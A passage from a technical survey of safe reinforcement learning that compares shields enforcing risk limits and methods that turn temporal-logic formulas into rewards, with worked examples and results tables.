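The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent does as much damage as possible everywhere else. It tracks how far the agent's choices have reduced the worst-case risk, rather than how much extra risk they add, again weighted by the probability of the path. It allows risky choices only once the total reduction is at least the initial worst-case risk minus the limit. In the three-state example, the required reduction is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. A cautious first action lowers the worst-case risk from 0.271 to 0.19, a reduction of 0.081, so the agent may then take the risky second action. In the two-branch environment, a risky action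 doesn't reduce the worst-case risk, so the shield blocks it in both branches.

This shield always enforces the limit, but it is not very permissive. It can block a choice whenever the agent's behaviour so far would also fit some unsafe policy, which is the case for most policies early in a run.

### Saturated shields

A shield doesn't need to block the risky action on both sides to stay within the limit. It could allow the action on the left and forbid it on the right, or the reverse. It could also allow the action on both sides with limited probability, for example up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. The total probability of harm is then at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5.

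Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. They prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield for any achievable limit. There are usually many, and choosing among them means deciding which branches can use the allowed risk.

The paper gives no general algorithm for computing a saturated shield, but it approximates one using records of an agent's behaviour. The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then considers the recorded choices one by one, each with the history that led to it, and adds a choice if even the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield stays within the limit on the probability of harm. The order matters because adding a useless risk early can prevent a valuable one from being added later.

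The online version starts without records and updates the shield after each episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield mid-episode would be unsafe, even if each version were safe on its own. In the two-branch environment, such a shield would allow the risky action on the left whenever the agent went left, and on the right whenever it went right, which again amounts to allowing policy C.

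### How these shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields in the slippery grid, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management task. The largest model had about 87,000 states. All four environments had a zero-risk policy, so the original δ-shield behaved like the classical shield for every positive δ.

The table shows the results for the reward-seeking agent with a limit of 20%. Each cell after the second column gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

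| Environment | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Optimistic | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; about 100% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; about 100% | 16.5%; about 100% | 9.7%; 91% |
| Smaller drone grid | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; about 100% | 24.2%; about 100% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Larger drone grid | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 58.6%; 97% | 20.0%; 74% |

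Only the classical shield and the one built from records stayed within the limit in all four environments, and the second allowed many more of the agent's choices. The additive δ-shield did better in the larger drone grid but provided no protection in two of the other environments. The pessimistic shield, which is not in the table, was almost exactly as restrictive as the classical one.

The optimistic shield did worst with an agent that acted at random. In the slippery grid, with a limit of 5%, this agent reached the pit with a probability of about 73%. Random behaviour spreads over many paths, each so unlikely that its extra risk stays within the budget. In their conclusion, Heck and colleagues list the optimistic shield among those that guarantee safety, but their theorem gives it only the weak guarantee, which did not keep the risk near the limit here.

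The shields built from records still interfere more than necessary. In the smaller drone grid, an agent trained to be cautious had only a 1.4% risk without a shield, but a shield with a 20% limit blocked about 15% of its choices. For the random agent in the same grid, the shield allowed no more than the classical shield did, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history. A variant that uses only the current state did better there, but was often much more restrictive elsewhere.

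The shields needed moderate computing resources. Including simulation time, the classical shield handled at least 2,200 decisions a second and the online shield at least 700. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer because it has to track longer histories. The shields built from behaviour added less than 500 MB of memory. They used a million steps of experience, although in most cases about 40,000 were enough to come close to their final permissiveness.

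### Probabilistic logic shields

All these shields require a model of how the environment changes state. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) needs only a model that estimates how likely each action is to be safe in the current state. Yang and colleagues write this model in ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to logical facts and rules. In their driving example, a neural network reports an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and a rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

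Instead of allowing or blocking actions, this shield changes their probabilities:

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(safe|s, a) / P_π(safe|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's own policy chooses action a in state s, and P(safe|s, a) is the safety model's estimate of the probability that this action is safe. P_π(safe|s) is the average of these estimates over all actions, weighted by π(a|s). Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula is Bayes' rule, and the result is the agent's policy conditional on the action being safe.

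To simplify the example, suppose that the car accelerates half the time and brakes otherwise, and that braking is always safe. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.22, which raises the average safety to about 0.84. But the car still accelerates more than a fifth of the time, even though it has a 72% chance of crashing when it does.

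Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, because the formula moves probability towards actions with above-average safety. The proof relies on the safety model's estimates, however, so it doesn't guarantee real safety if those estimates are wrong. The proof also doesn't limit the risk over a whole run. If each step were independently 99% safe, the chance of getting through a hundred steps safely would be about 37%. An action also stays possible unless the model gives it no chance of being safe.

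The formula's main advantage is that it is differentiable, so a neural policy can learn through the shield. The training method adds a penalty for choosing actions that are unsafe according to the model, and it can assess all available actions without executing them. Yang and colleagues prove that the method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. The proof relies on the policy gradient theorem, which for neural networks generally guarantees only a local optimum.

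The experiments used two grid games and a car-racing game, with five random seeds. With noisy sensors, the method led to 51% fewer violations than PPO without a shield and 25% fewer than a shield that rejects actions outright, but did not eliminate them. In the racing game, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors didn't capture the car's inertia.

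Looking several steps ahead made the probabilistic shield safer. In the Pacman game, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced a normalised violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. A fourth step raised the time for a single evaluation from 0.66 to 27 seconds, and Yang and colleagues reported no learning results for four steps.

### Requirements beyond avoiding bad states

Each limit so far has applied to a single probability, that of ever reaching a bad state. *SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, presents a shield for a richer language, Continuing Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (CPCTL). CPCTL's central operator, P≥q(φ), means that a run from the current state satisfies φ with probability at least q.

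CPCTL can combine several limits, for instance one on collisions and another on running out of battery. It can also nest them, as in the formula from the experiments:

P≥0.9(G P≥0.6(G not unsafe))

The inner part holds in a state if the agent, continuing with its policy, has at least a 60% chance of staying safe forever. The whole formula requires at least a 90% probability that the run stays in such states. If an agent enters a state where it has a 50% chance of disaster but avoids it, simple avoidance counts the run as a success, while the nested formula counts it as a failure. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest interpreting the states where the inner part fails as those where a human should take over, so that at least 90% of runs never need human intervention.

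CPCTL leaves out "or" between state formulas and can't require the agent to reach a goal. Its only temporal operator is a form of "until" that is also satisfied if the first condition holds forever and the second never occurs.

To enforce a formula, the shield extends each state with one promise for every probability in the formula. Each promise is a value that the agent must still achieve. When the agent acts, it submits a distribution over actions and new promises for each possible next state. The shield accepts these only if the new promises are achievable and their average is at least as high as the current promise.

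These promises avoid the two-branch problem. With a limit of 0.5, the agent starts by promising to avoid the bad state with probability 0.5. Before the environment sends it left or right, it must divide this promise between the two sides. If it promises 0 on the left, it can take the risky action there, but it must promise 1 on the right. It can therefore follow policy A or policy B, but not C. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which applies to shields that observe only the agent's choices on the current path, because here the agent must also reveal its plans for the other branch.

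Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the formula throughout training, and that the best policy the shield permits earns as much reward as the best safe policy. They search for this policy with PPO, which may not find it. They tested the method in a media-streaming task and three grid worlds, the largest of which had more than 100,000 states even with the coins left out of the safety model. They report only the rewards, under two versions of the formula, and don't compare the method with any other. As in Heck and colleagues' work, the guarantee requires knowing the transition probabilities exactly.

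## Shielding when the environment's dynamics are unknown

A classical shield needs a list of everything the environment might do after each action, and a shield that enforces an exact risk limit also needs the probabilities. People often turn to reinforcement learning because they have neither. An agent can gather this information by acting, but it learns how likely accidents are partly by having them, while a shield has to predict accidents before they happen. Researchers have dealt with this by using a simulator or rough prior knowledge, or by tolerating accidents early in training.

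A shield can allow unsafe actions if it treats probabilities estimated from a sample as exact. In the slippery grid, moving right from the bottom middle cell slides the agent into the hole with probability 0.2. Ten trial moves include no slide with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In that case the estimated risk is zero, so the shield never blocks the move.

### Intervals instead of estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026) replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. These intervals define a robust MDP, which gives each state and action a set of possible transition probabilities. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the true MDP lies inside the robust one with a stated confidence.

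They use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard interval for proportions. Suppose a robot has crossed a narrow ledge N times in a simulator without falling. If the true probability of a fall is p, a record this clean has probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The upper end of the interval is the value of p at which this probability drops to τ/2, where τ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = τ/2 gives

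p = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

With τ = 0.05 and N = 100, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^0.01, or about 3.6%. A fall rate of 3% is therefore still consistent with a hundred safe crossings, even though the estimate is zero.

Now suppose the only route to the goal crosses two such ledges, and the designer accepts a 5% risk of falling per run. The shield has to assume the upper end for both ledges, so after a hundred samples the risk of the route could be 1 − (1 − 0.036)², or 7.1%. The agent can still stay within 5% on average if it takes the route in at most 70% of its runs and stays put in the rest. More data relaxes this restriction:

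| Safe crossings sampled per ledge | Highest plausible fall rate per ledge | Highest plausible risk of the route | Share of runs in which the agent may take the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | 52.2% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 7.1% | 70% |
| 144 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.74% | 100% |

The table treats each interval separately, but the guarantee holds only if all of them are correct. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the total error allowance among the transitions. If the model has 1,000 possible transitions and the overall confidence is 95%, each interval gets τ = 0.00005. After 100 safe crossings, a fall rate of 10.1% per ledge is then still plausible. The agent needs 414 samples per ledge, instead of 144, before it may always take the route.

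No amount of data can prove that a transition never happens. The method therefore also requires prior knowledge of either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability that every possible transition exceeds. If the designer knows that no real transition has a probability below 5%, 72 identical outcomes in a row are enough to rule out any other outcome at τ = 0.05. With a minimum of 1%, 368 are needed.

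### Safety in the worst case

The shield treats the intervals as a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks transition probabilities within those intervals. This adversary is weaker than the classical construction's environment player, which can make any possible event happen at any time.

Before training, an algorithm computes the lowest risk the agent can achieve from each product state against this adversary. If the risk from the initial state exceeds the limit, no shield exists for the available data. Otherwise, the shield gives the agent a violation budget equal to the limit. With each move, the agent divides this budget among the possible next states, much as it divides its promises in *SC2*. Here, however, the shield checks the average of the shares under the least favourable probabilities within the intervals.

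If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield accepts respects the limit on the real MDP during and after training. The limit applies to each run, so a 5% limit allows a violation in one run out of twenty. The theorem also has a separate confidence level for the data set. At 95% confidence, up to one data set in twenty could produce a shield that fails to enforce the limit, and that shield would be used throughout training.

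Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the best reward available under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy as the intervals shrink. Their program may not find the policy that earns this reward, because it doesn't search over all possible budgets. It raises the budgets of all next states by the same margin and leaves the rest to PPO.

Violations occur while the method builds the model, because it samples every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. In the experiments, this sampling took place in a simulator. The intervals account for the limited number of samples but not for errors in the simulator, so the guarantee doesn't cover a robot on a real floor that is more slippery than the simulated one.

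### What the robust shields achieved

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. They compared two kinds of robust shield with a shield built from the true transition probabilities and one built from estimates taken as exact. One kind of robust shield was given the set of possible transitions, and the other was given only a minimum transition probability. Both used an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action.

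Both robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be constructed. In Pacman with slippery controls, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield existed. With somewhat larger samples, the agents were safe but earned low rewards, and with enough data their rewards came close to those under the true model. Agents using the shield based on plain estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level with small and medium samples.

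This supports the theory, but the test was lenient. Four of the six tasks allowed a violation in up to half of all runs. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and an agent that fails in 10% of episodes has about a one-in-five chance of completing all 15 without failing. The results are averages over three random seeds.

Even small environments require a lot of data. In a grid with 225 cells and five actions, taking 20,000 samples for each cell-action pair means 22.5 million simulated moves before training begins. Leaving irrelevant details out of the safety model greatly reduces the data needed. The Pacman map has 28 free cells, so there are up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost, but the safety model leaves out coins, so the shield needs only 4,624 states.

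### Cautious learning near the agent

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, let the agent learn the dynamics while it acts. They assume it starts with a rough idea of how its own moves work and can see the labels of all states within a fixed radius. They compare the agent to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands, and hovers a little longer each time.

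Hasanbeig and colleagues pair a Q-learner, which pursues the task, with a "pessimistic learner", which restricts the actions available to it. Before each move, the pessimistic learner calculates how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state within the next few steps, assuming that the agent chooses badly afterwards, and removes actions whose risk reaches a threshold. In an unfamiliar state, it looks as far ahead as the agent can see and allows only the safest action. As visits accumulate, it updates its estimates of the transition probabilities, looks less far ahead and allows more actions. The region open to exploration, which they call the safe padding, therefore grows with experience.

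One test of the padding used a 20 × 20 grid where the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells. Moves went astray 15% of the time, but the agent initially believed they always worked. Over 500 training episodes, it never entered an unsafe cell, while an agent without the padding did so in 36.48% of episodes. In a Pacman game with more than 80,000 states, the padding reduced the share of episodes in which a ghost caught the agent from 52.69% to 10.77%, which is still more than 2,000 failures over 20,000 episodes.

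The perfect record on the bridge is partly due to tuning. Hasanbeig and colleagues set the risk threshold to 0.82 because they knew how slippery the grid was, and they chose a viewing radius close to the width of the gap. They acknowledge that an unknown environment calls for more conservative values. A threshold of 0.82 is stricter than it sounds, because the calculation overestimates risk by assuming that an agent next to a hazard will move straight into it.

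The method's guarantees apply to the policy that Q-learning eventually converges to. During training, safety depends on the prior beliefs, and a wrong belief can cause an accident before the counts correct it. Shortening the lookahead in familiar states is also risky if danger develops slowly, as it does in the water tank.

### Inferring an automaton from past runs

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) covers the case where an agent may not have even a rough idea of its own dynamics. It builds the shield's model entirely from the agent's completed runs and rebuilds it regularly during training.

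The model is an automaton inferred with a variant of RPNI (regular positive and negative inference). The algorithm first arranges all recorded runs in a tree that branches wherever their actions differ. It then merges two nodes if the records that follow them don't contradict each other. For example, if a robot has reached two points in a corridor by different routes, and the same moves have had the same results from both, the algorithm may treat the points as one state. If the robot then hits a wall by turning left at the first point, the shield will also block a left turn at the second, even though the robot has never tried it there.

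Once the automaton exists, the shield solves the same safety game as in the 2017 construction. Waga and colleagues make two changes to keep a shield with little data from blocking everything. They require a long stretch of matching behaviour before merging two nodes, since merging too early can make safe actions look dangerous. They also count every untried action as safe.

The second change makes early violations part of the method, since the agent usually has to hit a wall somewhere before the shield can block similar moves. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the automaton covers everything the real system can do. This happens if the agent keeps trying all permitted actions and episodes are long enough to cover every state, but there is no bound on the number of accidents before then.

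The method needs no model, but it assumes that the system behaves deterministically once the agent's action and the environment's action are fixed, and that the shield can observe both. In the water tank, the shield observes the random inflow and outflow. Waga and colleagues removed from their benchmarks all randomness that the shield couldn't observe, so their results don't apply to the slippery floors in most of the other experiments.

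The experiments covered seven benchmarks, each run 30 times. In a car-racing game, dynamic shielding reduced the number of training episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77% compared with ordinary learning. In a grid shared with a randomly moving robot, it only reduced unsafe training episodes from about 6,996 to 5,623. The controllers trained with the shield in that grid were safe in 73% of test episodes, against 80% for those trained without it, probably because the shield had generalised too far and blocked useful moves. In a taxi game, shielding raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%.

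Waga and colleagues included the safe padding in these tests but gave it no prior knowledge. It often classified no action as safe, and the agent then explored as if it had no protection. This suggests that the good results in 2020 relied heavily on the agent's initial beliefs.

### A backup policy that takes over

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once. The task policy is trained for reward, and the backup policy is trained only to minimise the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking that action and following the backup policy from then on. If the risk is below the allowance for that step, the agent executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action.

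RECREG enforces regular safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton can recognise. These include every safety property that LTL can express. One property in the experiments, with a 22-state automaton, requires an agent that touches a bomb to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for two.

The allowances address the accumulation of risk that caused the δ-shield to fail. They must add up to no more than the overall limit, so dividing a 5% limit evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli find an even split too conservative and describe a running budget that subtracts only the immediate risk of each step.

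Their central theorem states that the overall limit holds if the allowances add up to no more than the limit and the backup policy's risk at the start is below the limit. As written, these conditions aren't sufficient. Suppose an episode has two steps, an overall limit of 10% and an allowance of 5% per step. In the first step, every action has a 9% chance of an accident, so the shield uses the backup policy. In the second, the task policy proposes an action with a 4.9% risk instead of a harmless one, and the shield accepts it. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049, or 13.5%. The argument works if the backup policy's starting risk and the allowances together add up to no more than the limit.

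How well the shield can check an action depends on what the designer knows, and RECREG has three modes:

- **Exact.** The designer supplies the transition probabilities. The shield works from the first episode, provided the starting risk fits into the limit as well.
- **Model-based.** The agent estimates the probabilities from its own experience and calculates the risk over a limited number of steps.
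- **Model-free.** The agent learns the risk of each action directly, much as Q-learning learns rewards.

Only the exact mode protects the agent from the start. The model-free mode is guaranteed to converge eventually, and the model-based guarantee begins once the agent has visited every state and action often enough. The required number of visits grows with (H/ε′)² × |S|, where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk, and |S| is the number of states. For one 400-cell test grid, a lookahead of four steps and an error of 1% give 64 million visits per state and action, before constant and logarithmic factors. No realistic training run makes nearly that many visits, so the evidence for the model-based mode is experimental.

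Early in training, an inaccurate shield may let a dangerous but high-reward action through, and the task policy may then keep proposing it after the shield has improved. RECREG prevents this by setting the value of a rejected action to zero, which is the lowest possible value because the theory assumes that rewards are never negative. This is a version of the punishment that Alshiekh and colleagues considered for post-shields.

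The main experiments used small environments and ten random seeds. The benefit of knowing the dynamics is clearest in Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states, one ghost and one piece of food that gives a reward of 1. The target was to avoid the ghost in 99% of episodes. For comparison, the table includes ProbShield, an earlier shield that is given the probabilities of the possible next states and divides a risk budget among them, and TRPO-Lag, which has no shield and penalises violations.

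| Method | Knows the transition probabilities | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | yes | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| ProbShield | yes | 99.3% | 0.966 |
| RECREG, model-based | no | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| RECREG, model-free | no | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| TRPO-Lag | no | 89.4% | 0.981 |
| Q-learning without protection | no | 39.6% | 0.989 |

Without the true probabilities, RECREG either stayed fairly safe but almost never got the food, or got the food but missed the safety target by a wide margin. The penalty method was as safe as the model-free mode and earned more reward. RECREG did better in smaller environments. On a slippery bridge with a 95% safety target, both learning modes were safe in 99.8% of episodes and earned nearly the maximum reward, while unprotected Q-learning was safe in only 36.8%.

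The results in the largest bomb grid are harder to judge because Goodall and Belardinelli give two targets for it, 99% in the results and 97.5% in the description of the environment. Across three safety properties, the two learning modes were safe in 96.7% to 99.6% of episodes. Five of these six results are below 99%, and one of those is also below 97.5%. All these figures cover the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out the period in which an agent with an untrained shield is most likely to have accidents.

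The exact mode earned more reward than ProbShield in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them, even though in theory it is ProbShield that should achieve the best reward within the overall limit. They think ProbShield's complicated action space makes learning difficult. The robust shields use the same kind of budgets and may have the same problem.

For games and robots that the agent sees through images, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict what happens next. The shield simulates 512 continuations of each proposed action and switches to the backup policy if more than 1% of them end in a violation. In Seaquest, where the rule was that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the shield cut the violation rate from 17.9 to 2.5 per 10,000. The average score was somewhat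 higher with the shield, though the difference is within the margin of error. In a simulated driving task, the violation rate fell from 8.4% to 0.4%, but the average reward also fell from 17.4 to 7.6.

The guarantee for small environments doesn't extend to these results. An allowance of 1% per step adds up to far more than 100% over a 1,000-step episode, and nobody has shown that the network's predictions are accurate enough.

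### Continuous motion and moving targets

All the guarantees for learned models rely on a finite state space or a finite abstraction of one. A robot moving through continuous space can have infinitely many positions and speeds, and its constraints often include deadlines. Yüksel and colleagues (2026) address this setting with dynamic STL constraints, where the place the robot has to reach may be moving. Because such a requirement has a deadline, a shield can enforce it during learning.

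Control engineers often handle continuous constraints with a barrier function, a number that stays at or above zero as long as the robot can still meet the constraint. Suppose a robot with a top speed of 2 metres a second must reach a vehicle within 30 seconds. The vehicle is 30 metres away and moves in unknown directions at up to 0.5 metres a second. Even if it flees, the robot can close the gap at 1.5 metres a second, so a suitable barrier function is

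b = 1.5 × (seconds left) − (distance in metres).

At the start, b is 45 − 30 = 15. While b is positive, the learning agent may move the robot freely. If the robot drives directly away from the vehicle while the vehicle also flees, b falls by 4 every second and reaches zero after 3.75 seconds. The shield then has to steer the robot straight towards the vehicle at full speed until b is positive again.

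This shield requires information about how the robot responds to commands and how fast the vehicle can go. It doesn't require the vehicle's route, any transition probabilities or a trained agent. If the vehicle can actually reach 1 metre a second, a robot that turns round when b is zero has 26.25 seconds to close a gap of about 39 metres, and ends up 13 metres short.

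## Turning a formula into reward

A shield restricts the agent's actions, but a separate reward function still defines the task. A formula can also supply the reward, because the automaton state in the product shows how far the run has progressed through the task.

Reward alone doesn't make exploration safe. Even a large penalty for falling into the hole changes the agent's estimates only after the first fall, so the agent needs a shield or some other prior knowledge to avoid that fall. Formula-based rewards are therefore meant to produce a final policy that satisfies the formula, without guaranteeing anything about the runs that lead to it.

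### Paying for acceptance

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 if a run ends in an accepting automaton state, meaning that it satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return is therefore the probability of satisfying the formula. In the slippery grid, the detour avoids the hole with probability 0.8, so its expected return is 0.8. The straight route goes through the hole and has an expected return of 0. The designer no longer has to work out how large a penalty for the hole must be. However, the scheme gives the same reward even when a run satisfies part of the formula only vacuously.

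Infinite tasks have no final state at which to give a reward. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) describes the standard solution for a known environment. This solution first finds the regions of the product where the agent can stay forever and keep visiting accepting states, then gives the agent a single reward of 1 on entering such a region. The maximum expected undiscounted return equals the maximum probability of satisfying the formula. But finding these regions requires knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner in an unknown environment doesn't know this.

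Their own method, logically constrained reinforcement learning, gives rewards repeatedly instead. Suppose a robot must visit offices A and B infinitely often. The automaton has one set of accepting states for each office, and the method keeps a list of the sets the robot still has to reach. When the robot reaches A, it gets a reward and A's set is removed from the list. It then gets no reward for staying in A or returning there until it has visited B, so it can keep collecting rewards only if it keeps visiting both offices.

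The agent needs information about which visits are due. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the current state of their automata always determines this. If an automaton's state stopped recording the last office visited as soon as the robot returned to the corridor, the list of due visits would have to be added to the product state.

Some formulas also require the agent to make a commitment. For example, "eventually stay in the yellow zone forever" (FG yellow) allows any number of early departures. The limit-deterministic automaton for this formula gives the agent an extra action, a jump, that changes the automaton state without moving the robot. The jump commits the agent to staying in the zone from then on. The agent then earns reward for every step in the zone, but leaving once sends the automaton to a trap state. The agent learns when to jump the same way it learns to move.

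The agent reads each label and updates the automaton state, without needing the transition probabilities or an explicit product. For finite environments, Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these rewards eventually finds a policy with the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. If no policy can satisfy it, the agent learns one that visits as many of the accepting sets as possible. These results depend on a suitable discount factor, and an ordinary constant one can be unsuitable.

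### When discounting favours the riskier policy

Discounting makes early rewards worth more, but under a formula without deadlines, reaching the goal late counts as much as reaching it early. Suppose one route always reaches the goal on the tenth move, and another reaches it on the second move half the time and otherwise never. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the reliable route is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the risky route is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the agent learns to take the risky route even though it fails half the time. When all runs stop at a fixed horizon, setting γ to 1 solves the problem.

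Infinite tasks can't do without discounting so easily. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions, which fits a robot that must return to its charger infinitely often. Door A always leads to a room where the robot can reach the charger every second step. Behind door B, the robot has a 60% chance of a room where it can stand on the charger at every step, and a 40% chance of a room with no charger and no exit. The robot earns 1 for each step on the charger:

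| Door | Probability of satisfying the formula | Expected return with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 / (1 − 0.9²) = 5.26 |
| B | 60% | 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.00 |

An agent that maximises return chooses B here, and in general does so if the chance of success behind B exceeds 1/(1 + γ). Voloshin and colleagues give the threshold as 1/2 for every discount factor, but their formula yields that value only as γ approaches 1. Weaker discounting therefore makes this problem worse. Stronger discounting raises the threshold but doesn't remove the problem, and it makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards.

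Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount factor only when the run visits an accepting state, so the number of steps between visits doesn't affect the return. Door A is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and door B is worth 6. Multiplying these values by 1 − γ gives 1 and 0.6, exactly the probabilities of satisfying the formula.

The match is less exact if failing runs also visit accepting states before they fail. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the best eventually discounted return falls short of the highest possible probability by at most

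2 × ln(1/γ) × O,

where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failing runs. With O = 5, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points for γ = 0.99 and 1 point for γ = 0.999. In an unknown environment, however, nobody knows O, and finite experience can't in general establish how close a policy is to the best one for an infinite task.

Eventual discounting also gives the agent no reason to hurry. A robot that reaches its charger every second step does no better than one that takes a thousand steps each time. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* uses an earlier scheme in which each step of waiting slightly reduces the return. The agent receives a reward of r at each accepting visit, and the discount factor is 1 − r there and 1 − r² elsewhere. With r = 0.1, the two factors are 0.9 and 0.99. Door A then has a value of about 0.92 and door B 0.6,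 so the agent chooses the reliable door and still slightly prefers to get there sooner.

The proof by Hasanbeig and colleagues also allows a discount factor that is 1 wherever the agent earns no reward. With a constant factor, the proof's central step fails in the two-door example. That step requires the ratio of return to probability of success to be the same for every policy, but here it is 5.26 for A and 10 for B.

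### A reward machine for fetching coffee

An automaton for a formula only accepts or rejects. A reward machine attaches a number to each transition, so a designer can also pay for partial or better results. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate the idea with a grid world in which a robot must fetch coffee and take it to the office without stepping on any decorations. In LTL, the task is "F(coffee and F office) and G not decoration". Its machine has two working states and ends the run when the robot succeeds or breaks something:

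| Machine state | Label of the new cell | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | decoration | end | 0 |
| No coffee | office or empty | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | office | end | 1 |
| Has coffee | decoration | end | 0 |
| Has coffee | coffee or empty | Has coffee | 0 |

The same step into the office earns a reward of 1 with coffee and 0 without, so the agent must choose actions based on both its cell and the machine state. A faulty coffee detector would send the robot to the office without coffee.

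A reward machine can represent any reward that depends on the history through a finite number of machine states. That covers loops, alternatives and fixed orders, but not unlimited counting, such as a reward for the number of times the robot has visited a cell. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) shows the advantage over simple acceptance with a mining task, in which an agent must find equipment, then ore, and take the ore to market. The machine gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the agent has a reason to prefer platinum even though both deliveries complete the task. The paper also extends reward machines so that a transition can give a random reward, for instance because market prices vary.

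### One transition, several updates

Programmers usually give the agent a reward function it can query but not inspect. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue there is little reason to hide the function, since someone had to write it. An agent that can read the reward machine's transition table can work out what reward it would have received in a machine state other than its current one.

Suppose the robot has no coffee and steps from the corridor into the office. An ordinary learner records that this move earned nothing and left the machine in *No coffee*. But the table also shows that the same move would have earned 1 and ended the run if the machine had been in *Has coffee*. The agent can therefore make two updates. If all its estimates start at 0 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, they are:

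- Q(corridor, *No coffee*, enter office) stays at 0.
- Q(corridor, *Has coffee*, enter office) rises from 0 to 0.5.

The second update uses counterfactual experience, meaning experience computed for a machine state the agent wasn't in. This lets the robot begin learning the way to the office before it has found coffee. A machine with ten working states would produce ten updates from every move.

These updates are valid because the machine doesn't affect the environment. As *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the next environment state depends only on the current one and the action. Each computed experience is therefore as probable as a real one. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this fact to prove that Q-learning with counterfactual experience still converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The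 argument would fail if a full cup made the robot slower and the environment state didn't record the cup, because the robot would then learn about walking with coffee from moves it made without coffee.

The technique requires an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning or a deep Q-network, which can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose. Voloshin and colleagues apply the same idea to the automata for infinite LTL tasks.

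Counterfactual experience can also reduce accidents, though it can't prevent the first one. If the robot breaks a decoration on its way to the coffee, the agent can update its estimates for taking the same step while carrying coffee too, without having to break a decoration again.

### Shaping that keeps the optimal policy

The coffee robot gets no reward until it completes the whole task, which may take a randomly exploring agent a long time. The problem gets worse if another reward competes with the formula. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that had to keep visiting red, green and yellow zones while avoiding a blue one. It also got a reward of 1 for each visit to a small purple zone. When the formula gave reward only at accepting states, the agent collected the purple rewards and ignored the formula.

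Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which policies are optimal. The designer assigns each product state a number Φ, its potential, and adds

γΦ(next) − Φ(current)

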